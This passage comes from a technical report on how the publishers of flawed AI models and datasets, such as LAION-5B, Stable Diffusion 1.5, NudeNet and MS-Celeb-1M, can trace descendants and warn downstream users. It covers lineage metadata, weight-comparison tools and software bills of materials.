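that is, everything in S that was in the old list but is missing from the new one. Entries that the holder added from elsewhere stay. Nobody has to look at an image, and LAION doesn't have to know that the holder exists. The deleted entries give little away, because only about one in 29,000 of them is a match in the first version and about one in 79,000 in the second.

Small subsets need this treatment too. A random sample of 100 million entries from LAION-5B would contain nearly 40 of the 2,236 links, so a laboratory that used under 2% of the dataset couldn't assume it had avoided them.

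The repair also loses some data that nobody objected to, between 1% and 3% of the original list, which is small for a training set of this size. A more serious limit is that a laboratory can't match its images against the new list if it has resized them and thrown away the links and original hashes. The repair also covers only what the child-protection organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on links to that known material, many of them probably dead. Before LAION did its matching, Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real problem could be two to five times as large as what his team had found.

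LAION urged laboratories to move to the new version, but its account contains no figure for how many did. Anyone who wants the new datasets must first state an affiliation on Hugging Face, which creates a list of recipients that could help LAION if it finds another flaw. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) reports that people who build datasets have trouble tracing use after release, and recommends registration for that reason. The list will still miss people who get the data from another recipient, which LAION's licence allows.

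The comparison does not change models already trained on LAION-5B, and even retraining them on the cleaned data might not remove their ability to produce abuse images. Thiel was cautious in his report about how much the abuse images in the dataset had changed what the models could produce, since an image model can also combine things it has learned separately. Retraining would end the use of the victims' images, but a developer who wanted to prevent harmful output would also need other safeguards.

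### What happened to Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, and that he knew of no model that had been removed in the nine days since the report came out. He was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator the company Runway released in 2022. He guessed that "probably thousands" of other models derived from it. The report recommended that platforms stop distributing derived models that lacked safety measures.

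This model's card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, lists the model's two sources as the weights of version 1.2 and a selection from LAION's data called "laion-aesthetics v2 5+". In terms of the formula t × c × r, the first link in this lineage was therefore fully traceable.

The model stayed on Hugging Face for eight more months. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), AI safety researchers reported that people had downloaded it more than six million times in a single month, making it the most popular image generator on the site. They asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model and got no direct answer. The model disappeared on 29 August 2024, shortly after their questions and one day before LAION released its cleaned dataset.

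Hugging Face told the researchers that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source* the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. This explanation may be true, but it was useless as a warning because it gave users no reason to stop using their copies.

Many users learned of the removal when their software stopped working. Diffusers, a popular code library for image generators, looked up Runway's page to determine how to load certain model files, and the lookup failed once the page was gone. Dhruv Nair posted a workaround on Hugging Face. People who had the old files saved on their computers could keep using them, and everyone else could point the software to another copy of the model. In a forum thread about the missing page, a user called aki0327 asked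 for access to be restored, and another user recommended a repository "with the same content". The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for one such copy, uploaded by a Hugging Face user, labels it a mirror of the deprecated original.

These people may all have meant well. Their program was broken, they found the quickest way to fix it, and neither Nair's post nor the forum thread gave them a reason to hesitate. Removing a model that others load by name interrupts their work, which most warnings don't do. But if the removal comes without an explanation, users will treat it as a fault and fix their program without addressing the flaw that prompted the removal.

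The fine-tunes had their own weights, so they didn't depend on Runway's page. The researchers found Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives still available on Civitai, another site for sharing models. Civitai told them that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. Its claim not to know is hard to accept, since the model card describes the training data.

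Some users will ignore any warning. The child-safety non-profit Thorn, in a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), wrote that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making abuse images in offender communities on the dark web. Warnings can't help there, because they only work when the operator would rather not have the flaw.

Giving users advance notice can also backfire when some of them want to keep the flawed item. In 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That episode didn't concern Stable Diffusion 1.5 in particular, but a publisher planning to withdraw a model would face the same problem, because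 warning honest users early also gives others time to make copies.

### NudeNet and the developer who lost his account

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. In October 2025, C3P announced that nearly 680 of the images contained known or suspected abuse of minors or other harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been available since June 2019 through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers.

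404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, who makes mobile apps, uploaded the dataset to Google Drive without knowing it contained child sexual abuse material. His warning was Google's automatic suspension of his accounts, which in effect accused him of wrongdoing. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

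The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's announcement *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes how the charity sent a removal notice to the administrators of Academic Torrents, after which the images were no longer available there. The charity also found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The researchers were named in these works, and most presumably gave an email address. The announcement includes general advice for researchers but doesn't mention writing to any of these researchers.

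C3P looked more closely at 50 of the works. Thirteen had used the images, and 29 had relied on the trained classifier. These proportions may not hold for the rest, but a message sent only to people who had downloaded the images would probably have missed many of the users. The two kinds of user also need different instructions. Those with the images may be committing a crime by keeping them, while those with only the classifier have to decide whether they are willing to keep using it.

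NudeNet should have been an easier case than LAION-5B. It is thousands of times smaller, and the charity had already compiled a list of likely users. Sending 250 emails would have taken very little work compared with the search that found the images.

### Retracted face datasets that stayed in use

Both cases follow a pattern that researchers had documented years earlier. In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people. Duke University's DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos, went offline at around the same time. An investigation had raised concerns about how the datasets' creators had collected the images and how others were using them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied what the withdrawals achieved by examining 946 papers that cited these two datasets, a third dataset,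 or datasets and models derived from any of the three.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original still available | Yes, from two sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times in 2020 and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, because they kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list.

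The DukeMTMC column is more discouraging. The takedown succeeded in that the researchers couldn't find the original anywhere, yet papers used the dataset more often than the one that was still online. Most of that use was through derivatives, particularly DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that was already more popular than the original. Withdrawing a dataset therefore has to include withdrawing the versions people actually use, which often belong to someone else.

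Copies of MS-Celeb-1M circulated among established researchers. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a challenge at a major computer vision conference in 2019. That study then used the same version to experiment on a realistic system. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that researchers had by then built at least two more datasets from MS-Celeb-1M to test whether face recognition treats ethnic groups fairly.

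It would be harsh to blame all of these users, because nobody had clearly told them to stop. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", which sounds like a project ending naturally. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research-ethics rules, but not officially. Afterwards one dataset's website contained only filler text and the other's didn't load. Runway made almost exactly the same mistake five years later with its "planned deprecation".

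People who shared models trained on a dataset also often left out its conditions of use. Microsoft had restricted MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research, but only three of 21 repositories with models trained on it carried the same restriction. A warning in a dataset's licence or on its home page would probably be passed on no more often.

There are better ways to withdraw a dataset. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises a framework under which a withdrawal notice gives the reasons, a timeline, a plan for limiting harm, a way for users to appeal and rules for any later access. Under the same framework, research publishers should require authors to confirm that they aren't using a withdrawn version. This requirement looks the most promising, since it reaches authors when they have a publication at stake, though it does nothing about companies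 that never publish. A plain label where researchers look for the data also helps. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows the page for Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, on the site Papers with Code, with a banner telling visitors not to use the dataset.

### Do people adopt corrected labels?

Wrong labels cause less alarm than illegal images, and a publisher can usually correct them without removing any data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm first flagged doubtful labels. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers agreed with the existing label. On average, about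 half of the flagged labels were wrong.

The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet, the most influential of the image datasets, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These figures are minimums for most of the datasets, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

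Northcutt and colleagues released corrected test sets, but not every error had a clear correction. For 1,428 of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, most of the workers agreed on a single better label. For the rest, they disagreed, saw two right answers or saw none. Users can't apply these corrections as mechanically as a software patch, and two careful people might repair the same dataset differently.

The benefit of switching to corrected labels is also uncertain. When the researchers removed or corrected the bad labels, the ranking of the models they tested stayed the same, but the errors mattered more when they were more common. If the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet rose by just 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50, apparently because larger models learn to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. People choosing a model for messy real-world data therefore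 have good reason to use corrected labels, but those writing papers have less, because scores on the new labels can't be compared with years of published scores on the old ones.

Publishing a correction doesn't reveal who has adopted it, and careless naming makes this very hard to find out. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* points out that people use versions interchangeably when they lack clear numbers, and gives the example of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that students and researchers have used for decades. If a paper reports accuracy on "ImageNet" without naming the version of the labels, a reader can't tell whether it used the corrected ones.

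Some benchmarks no longer have anyone to issue a correction. For these, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups publish lists of benchmarks people should stop using, with a report on each. Users could then check a central list instead of dozens of home pages, provided they knew about it.

### Who heard, and what anyone counted

| Case | Who received a direct message | How other users could find out | What people counted |
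|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Child-protection organisations; LAION heard from a journalist | Press, LAION's website, the cleaned release | 2,236 links removed |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hugging Face, Civitai and Runway, through researchers' questions | Press, error messages, forum posts | Downloads before removal |
| NudeNet | Administrators of Academic Torrents | C3P's announcement, press | More than 250 academic works; 50 examined |
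| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC | No direct notice to users described | Press, defunct websites | Uses in papers after withdrawal |
| Label errors | No direct notice to users described | The paper, a website, corrected files | Wrong labels |

The direct messages went mostly to whoever hosted the data or model, who could take it down, and rarely to people who had already built something from it. The counts cover flaws found, items removed or people still using the data, but not copies cleaned or models retrained.

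Peng and colleagues' method is the easiest of these to repeat. A publisher could sample new papers and code repositories every year after a withdrawal to see whether use declines. This would miss private and commercial use, and a decline might only mean that researchers had moved on to newer data. To measure repairs, the publisher would also need a list of who had the dataset and to ask them what they did with it. LAION's registration form makes that possible for Re-LAION-5B, at least for people who got the data directly.

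## Can every descendant of a flawed model or dataset be found?

A publisher with no list of recipients has to search public records for descendants. For models on Hugging Face, the search takes a few lines of code, but it finds only descendants whose makers stated where their models came from. Researchers can find some of the others by comparing the models or reading their documentation.

### Searching Hugging Face

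A model card on Hugging Face can begin with structured metadata. Someone who has fine-tuned or quantised a model, or trained an adapter for it, can enter the original model's Hugging Face identifier in the base_model field, and someone who merges models can list several. Hugging Face infers the relationship (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy) unless the publisher specifies it. The site then links the new model to its parent and lets visitors filter for everything made from a particular model. These links make up that model's "model tree". A similar field, datasets, lists the training data.

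Each base_model entry also becomes a tag. For instance, a fine-tune of Google's multilingual BERT model in *training methods bootstrap*, a table of model records, has the tag "base_model:finetune:google-bert/bert-base-multilingual-cased". To list all the descendants of a flawed model, its publisher can search for these tags repeatedly:

1. Search for every model whose tags name the flawed model as its base.
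2. Add the results to a list, and run the same search for each of them.
3. Repeat with each new batch, skipping models already on the list, until nothing new turns up.

The skipping matters because a merge has several parents and can turn up more than once. Hugging Face's *Search the Hub* explains how to run searches from a program. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* shows that the company's software library can also request a property called childrenModelCount, which could help a publisher find the models with the most children first. The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer*, a public tool, counts descendants in much the same way but stops after ten rounds. Ten rounds cover the Granite family's five generations but would miss most of the 40-step chain that starts from Cohere's Command R model.

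Ma and colleagues used a similar crawler, which followed fine-tuning links both up and down from each starting model. They traced most of the models they collected to 161 ancestors, and also found 26 original models with family trees more than 1,000 models wide. They started from models used in Hugging Face applications, so their sample favours popular families. Models on the rest of the site may be less concentrated among a few ancestors.

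Even if every publisher filled in the fields honestly, a search would miss some descendants. The base_model field takes Hugging Face identifiers, so it cannot record a parent that exists only on another site. None of the four relationship types covers distillation. If someone deletes a model in the middle of a chain, a search from the top will probably stop there, even if the cards further down still name the deleted model. A search for descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have to start from Runway's original name and from the name of every mirror.

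The results also show the accounts that uploaded models, not the companies that run them. Hugging Face applications can list the models they use, but only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues collected did so.

### How many links are missing

Publishers can leave all of this out, since a model card is not required, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base_model tag on 29.6% of 1,922,385 models and a datasets tag on 7.1%. The *Base model explorer*, another public search tool, puts the base-model figure at 37.95% of about 887,000 models, and the smaller total suggests an older count. Any AI-BOM generated from these fields has the same gaps, which is why *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) left missing entries blank.

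Part of the difference between the two tags may come from software that writes cards automatically. One such card in *training methods bootstrap* names Google's Gemma 3 as the parent but describes the training data as unknown. Training software has to load a parent model by name, but the data may be an unnamed file on someone's computer.

The 29.6% is not the share of derived models with a declared parent, because the total includes original models, which have no parent to declare. If o is the share of originals, the share of derived models that declare a parent is

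d = 0.296 / (1 − o)

If half the models on the site are originals, about 59% of the derived models have a documented parent, compared with 37% if only a fifth are originals. So the often quoted finding that most models have no documented parent is compatible with either fairly good or poor documentation of derived models.

These counts don't measure how often a declared parent is wrong. The evidence on that comes from individual disputes, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes three. In June 2024 the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, users who compared weights found that Reflection-70B, advertised as a breakthrough fine-tune, did not match its maker's claims. In 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Each time, the analysis depended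 on someone with the right skills choosing to do it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite fraud, in which someone falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. A warning system that relies on a false entry will miss the model when its true parent is flawed and send a false alarm when the wrongly named parent is.

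Missing links matter more the longer the chain, because a search from the top needs every link on the way down. If publishers declare each link with probability d, independently of one another, the share of models in generation k that the search can find is

t = dᵏ

With d = 0.6, a model three generations down is traceable with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

| Probability that a link is declared | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 5th |
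|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 72.9% | 59.0% |

Large families tend to have most of their members in later generations. A family shaped like IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 18 direct descendants and 128 more distant ones. With d = 0.6, a search would find about 11 of the 18. Even if all 128 were in the second generation, it would find only about 46 of them, for a total of 57 out of 146, or 39%. The real Granite family may be larger than 146, since researchers mapped it from declared links.

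Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because people who document one model tend to document the next. At the other extreme, with d = 0.6, 60% of chains might be complete and the rest might have no declared links, so t would be 60% in every generation. The third-generation figure therefore plausibly lies between 21.6% and 60%.

People can also fill in missing links later. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose missing entries by hand. The site has more than three million models, so this can only help with the most popular ones.

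### Comparing weights

Anyone who can download two models can compare their weights directly to check whether they are related, even if the chain between them is broken. This works because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes the comparison in five steps:

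1. It reads the index at the start of a model file and works out which parts to download. For a model with 7 billion parameters it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes.
2. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large weight matrix. The positions depend only on the matrix's function, layer and size, so samples from two models of the same shape line up number for number.
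3. It measures how similar the samples are. One measure is the cosine, cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²), which is 1 for proportional lists of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Three others compare the spread of the weights in each layer, some smaller sets of weights that the tool can read in full, and the matrices' singular values, which stay the same if someone rotates a matrix to disguise it.
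4. It combines the four measures into a probability that the models are related. If it can't compute one of them, it substitutes the average value for unrelated models.
5. It reports a relationship if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it calls the evidence suggestive.

A heavily quantised copy of Mistral 7B, an open model, had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

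Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose parents they had confirmed from the publishers' documents. The tool had to choose among eight possible parents, and it picked the right one for all 13 of the models they scored. It gave no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

This result is very good, but the test was very small. Thirteen correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a true error rate of about 20%, and no false matches in 107 are compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3%. The score also leaves out two models whose parents the tool did not confirm. It found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The other model was a copy quantised in a format that the tool can't unpack. The tool ranked its true parent first but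 gave no verdict.

The 0.90 threshold suits disputes over copying, where a false accusation is the worst outcome, but a warning needs a lower one. For a serious flaw such as a backdoor, the rule p × H > C can justify a warning at a probability of only 1%, so a publisher should also write to the makers of models in the "suggestive" range. Bin Adil and Aamir trust the rankings more than the probabilities, which are only rough because they fitted them to artificial examples.

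The computing time is manageable. At two minutes each, checking all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face would take one computer about 12 years, but a thousand computers would finish in less than five days. Many models would take less time because they have fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the index alone would rule out many others that have the wrong shape. The tool's reference database covers only 37 foundation models, but the publisher of a flawed model could add that model to it.

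Similarity doesn't show which of two related models came first. This hardly matters when the flaw is in an original base model, because every relative is a descendant. But if the flaw first appeared in a fine-tune, the publisher needs to distinguish that model's descendants from its parent and siblings. Upload dates help, though Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face gave all its oldest models the same creation date. A method called MoTHer links the models whose weights are closest, then uses the shape of their weight distributions to infer which model in each pair is the parent.

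Merges need another step, because the question is how much of each parent they contain. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average, so a sample y from the merge should be roughly the same average of the samples xᵢ from its parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

Solving this directly works badly. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and almost identical, so very different values of α fit about equally well. Subtracting the base model's sample x₀ from everything leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made:

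y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Changes from separate training runs usually have little in common, so ordinary least squares can estimate each parent's share of a merged model. The published recipe for Monarch-7B combines three parents in shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list omitted the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the calculation gave one of that model's grandparents a weight of 0.44. This was wrong as a description of how the model was made, but a warning based on it would still have gone to the right family of models.

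Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a student model has none of its teacher's weights. Someone can also deliberately hide a model's origin from this method with enough further training. Most people who leave a model's origin blank are probably careless rather than dishonest, so deliberate disguise should matter less for warnings than for copyright disputes.

### Testing models without their weights

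In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstruct family trees for models that companies offer only through an online service. They use log-likelihoods, which measure the probability a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's answers, and models later fine-tuned from that one tend to inherit the increase.

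For each pair of models f and m, their method, TRACE-Edge, calculates the average change δ in log-likelihood from f to m on each task. If f is m's parent, one task should improve and the others should stay about the same. The score for f as the parent of m is therefore

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes, and δ_min is the lowest. The method then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

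Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model R on mathematics to make A, which raises the log-likelihood of mathematical answers by 0.5. Someone else then fine-tunes A on translation to make B, which raises the log-likelihood of translations by 0.3. From A to B only translation improves, so A scores 0.3 as B's parent. From R to B both tasks improve, so R scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the method correctly identifies A as the parent. But if the mathematics training had raised the log-likelihood by 0.7, R would have scored 0.4, and the method would have wrongly identified R as the parent.

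Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees, most with seven models, and measured how often each method named the right parent. They tried it with examples from the actual training data and with fresh examples of the same kind:

| Method | What the tester needs | With training examples | With fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every model as a child of the root | Nothing | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Similarity of outputs | Outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
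| TRACE-Set, a simpler variant | Log-likelihoods | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods | 74.0% | 55.8% |

A publisher tracing a flaw through strangers' models will rarely have their training data, so the last column is the relevant one. There the advantage over comparing outputs is small, and in the trees based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge did worse than treating every model as a child of the root. Comparing weights found every link in all the trees, though not its direction, so it is the better method when the weights are available.

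The method also requires the tester to have every model in the family, including intermediate ones. It assigns each model a parent from the list, so if the true parent is missing, it will assign a wrong one. It excludes merges, and the tester must know which tasks were used for fine-tuning. These conditions are hard to meet on a site with so many undeclared links. They also mean that TRACE-Edge can order known relatives but can't discover new ones.

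Model Provenance Testing, an earlier method that Ogawa and colleagues describe, seems better suited to finding descendants. It checks whether two models agree on the next word more often than unrelated models do. It needs only the models' outputs, but it doesn't show which model came first.

### Clues in cards and settings

Publishers who leave the base_model field empty may still mention the parent in the text of the card. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) measured how often the card text mentions the parent, using HuggingBench, a benchmark built from Hugging Face records of December 2024. One of its tasks is to identify the base model of a derived model. The benchmark's cards have their metadata block removed, so Podstawski extracted every model identifier from the remaining text and ranked them in order of appearance. The correct parent was among them in 54.3% of 2,055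 cases, almost always in first place.

A graph method that predicts missing links from the pattern of known ones put the right parent first in only 44.2% of cases, but it works well in combination with model cards. On a score that gives 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, the cards averaged 0.542, the graph method 0.549 and the combination 0.831. So the graph method often succeeds on models whose cards don't mention the parent.

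These figures probably overstate how well both methods work, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from the site's own lineage records. Every model in the test therefore had a recorded parent, and people who leave that field blank are likely to write shorter model cards, or none.

Configuration files are harder to skip, because common software can't load a model without one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used the names of the settings in these files, together with the models' tags, to predict missing licences and reuse methods (such as fine-tuning or quantisation) for 167,089 language models. Fine-tuning and quantisation change these settings in different ways. Derived models often lose general settings such as "temperature" and gain ones specific to their task or quantisation.

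Their method predicts how a model was made but doesn't identify its parent. It raised the number of chains in which every step has a known type from 31,795 to 131,788. Knowing the type would help a publisher decide what to put in a warning, since an adapter and a quantised copy need different repairs. The files can also name the parent. The file for rockchatbot, which Ajibode and colleagues reproduce, contains the identifier of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, apparently its parent.

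### Tracing datasets

Datasets have no weights to compare, and their records are worse than those for models. Ma and colleagues found links to other datasets for only 68 of 2,406 datasets, or 2.8%, and no chain had more than one step. People who build datasets routinely reuse each other's work, but they tend to mention it in papers and blog posts, where a crawler that reads Hugging Face pages won't find it.

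Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, had AI agents read those documents. They started with 83 popular datasets for post-training, and for each one the agents worked through four steps:

1. Check that the dataset exists on Hugging Face, and take the earlier of its upload date and its paper's publication date as its release date.
2. Collect its description page and any papers, code repositories and blog posts to which the page leads.
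3. Extract the datasets that went into it, with the type of reuse, the supporting evidence and a confidence rating. The agents must leave out datasets that the documents mention only as benchmarks or for comparison.
4. Merge duplicates, match informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and discard any source released later than the dataset itself. Each remaining source then goes through the same four steps.

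People reviewed the extractions that had been rated low-confidence. The resulting graph had 971 links among 430 datasets, many times more links than Ma and colleagues had found among far more datasets. Much of the lineage that looks missing is therefore public, but in a form that a simple search misses. The same laboratory's *OpenDataArena* (2025) includes a public tool for exploring dataset lineage.

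Li and colleagues used the graph to trace leaked test questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The makers of Caco-1.3M, a training set for mathematical reasoning, did not include the benchmark, so a developer who checked its list of sources for Omni-MATH would have found nothing. But two of those sources had taken in Omni-MATH questions directly:

| Dataset | Where its Omni-MATH questions came from | Share of Omni-MATH it contains |
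|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | Omni-MATH | 79.48% |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | The two datasets above | 37.95% |

Lineage shows which datasets to compare, but only a comparison of their texts could give the last figure. Caco-1.3M contains less than half the share found in DeepScaleR, so many of the questions must have dropped out along the way. In all, Li and colleagues found leaked questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets.

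The people to warn are those who relied on the Omni-MATH score of a model trained on Caco-1.3M, so identifying that dataset is only one step. Finding the models trained on it depends on the datasets field, which 93% of models lack.

The graph also matters for repairs, because the same data can reach a dataset by more than one route. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because its makers had included both a dataset and a larger one that already contained it. Someone who replaced only the smaller one with a corrected version would leave the flawed entries in the larger one. A flaw in a popular source can also spread widely, as nineteen other datasets in the graph draw directly on the MATH benchmark's competition problems.

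The agents can only find what somebody wrote down. They miss sources that a dataset's makers hid or forgot to mention, and data that got in without anyone noticing. For example, Claude 3's invented facts reached Claude 4 through ordinary web pages, so no list of sources would have included Claude 3.

In principle, a tester can look for traces of a dataset in the model itself. Ogawa and colleagues describe a method by Maini and colleagues (2024) that uses log-likelihoods to test whether a model was trained on a particular collection of documents. The method could help check a few important models whose makers won't name their data, but the tester must already suspect a specific dataset.

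### What outsiders can't see

A company can do much better with its own models. Suppose a bank's training system starts a job only after recording the parent model and the datasets, and its servers run only models that have such a record and a named owner. When a base model turns out to be flawed, the bank can use one query to find the affected services and whom to call about each. Software for much of this record-keeping has existed for years. Podstawski cites several systems that track the versions and lineage of models, including ModelDB (2016) and MLflow (2018).

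A registry of this kind has two advantages over a public hub. Its records are compulsory, so d is close to 1 and depth hardly matters, and it covers deployments as well as models. But it misses anything that bypasses the system, such as a model that an engineer downloads to a laptop for a quick test. Its records also begin only when a model enters the company, so if the bank records only that it downloaded a fine-tune from Hugging Face, it still depends on the public record for everything further upstream.

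Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it on a private server and use it in a product without publishing anything. The download count on the original model's page doesn't identify these people, and outsiders have no weights or model cards to examine. Nobody knows how many such models exist, so even a search that found every public descendant would leave the total number of descendants unknown.

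Providers of closed models may be in a better position to warn people than publishers of open ones. A company that fine-tunes its closed model for customers on its own servers has a list of the resulting models and the customers who pay for them. But outsiders can't tell which datasets went into the closed model, or whether it learned from another model's output. Someone who finds poison in a public dataset therefore doesn't know which laboratories used it, and only those laboratories can check whether their closed models are affected. The finder can only publish a notice precise enough for them to check against their own records.

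## Can a warning be matched against an SBOM or an AI-BOM?

Anyone who receives a notice about a flawed model or dataset has to work out whether they use it. For ordinary code, companies can search an SBOM, which lists a product's components. The search takes seconds if the list is complete and uses the same names as the notice. Models are harder to check because the flaw may be in training data that the operator has never had and that the running system doesn't need.

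### How a lookup works

Log4Shell, a security flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency. A company with SBOMs for its products could search them for Log4j instead of having to inspect each product or ask each supplier.

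The search compares every component in the SBOM with the advisory. A component matches if

(its identifier is the one in the advisory AND its version is in V) OR its hash is in H

where V is the set of affected versions and H is the set of hashes of files known to have the flaw. The identifier is often a package URL, a standard string that gives a package's source, name and version. One affected release of Log4j, for example, is "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1". The SBOM's dependency relationships then show which products contain the matching component and what brought it in.

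An exact copy of a model uploaded under a new name has a new identifier but the same hash, so a hash search could find the mirrors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that an identifier search would miss. But any change to a file changes its hash, so a fine-tuned model can't be traced to its parent by hash. A warning about the parent can be matched to the fine-tuned model only if the bill of materials names the parent.

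Matching already works for the software around a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists the packages used in a data analysis and looks each one up in two public vulnerability databases. In a test on a program that predicts cancer outcomes, the paper reports a precision of 96.2% for the matches, which doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed. The tool's AI-BOM also records a hash of the model and the source of its training data, but the databases cover flaws in software, so the lookup would not have found a poisoned dataset.

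### The 2026 minimum elements for SBOMs

On 29 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies from around the world replaced the US government's 2021 baseline for SBOMs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and signature. The other eight describe each component:

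| Component field | Use in a lookup |
|---|---|
| Name | Lets a person recognise the component |
| Producer | Separates components with the same name and suggests whom to contact |
| Identifiers | Let software match the component to an advisory |
| Version | Shows whether the component is in the affected range |
| Hash value and hash algorithm (two fields) | Identify the exact file |
| Dependency relationship | Shows what includes the component |
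| Licence | None |

The 2021 baseline covered only a product's top-level components. The new one covers all of them, including components of components. In CISA's example, this should let recipients conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. An SBOM author who leaves a field blank should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it.

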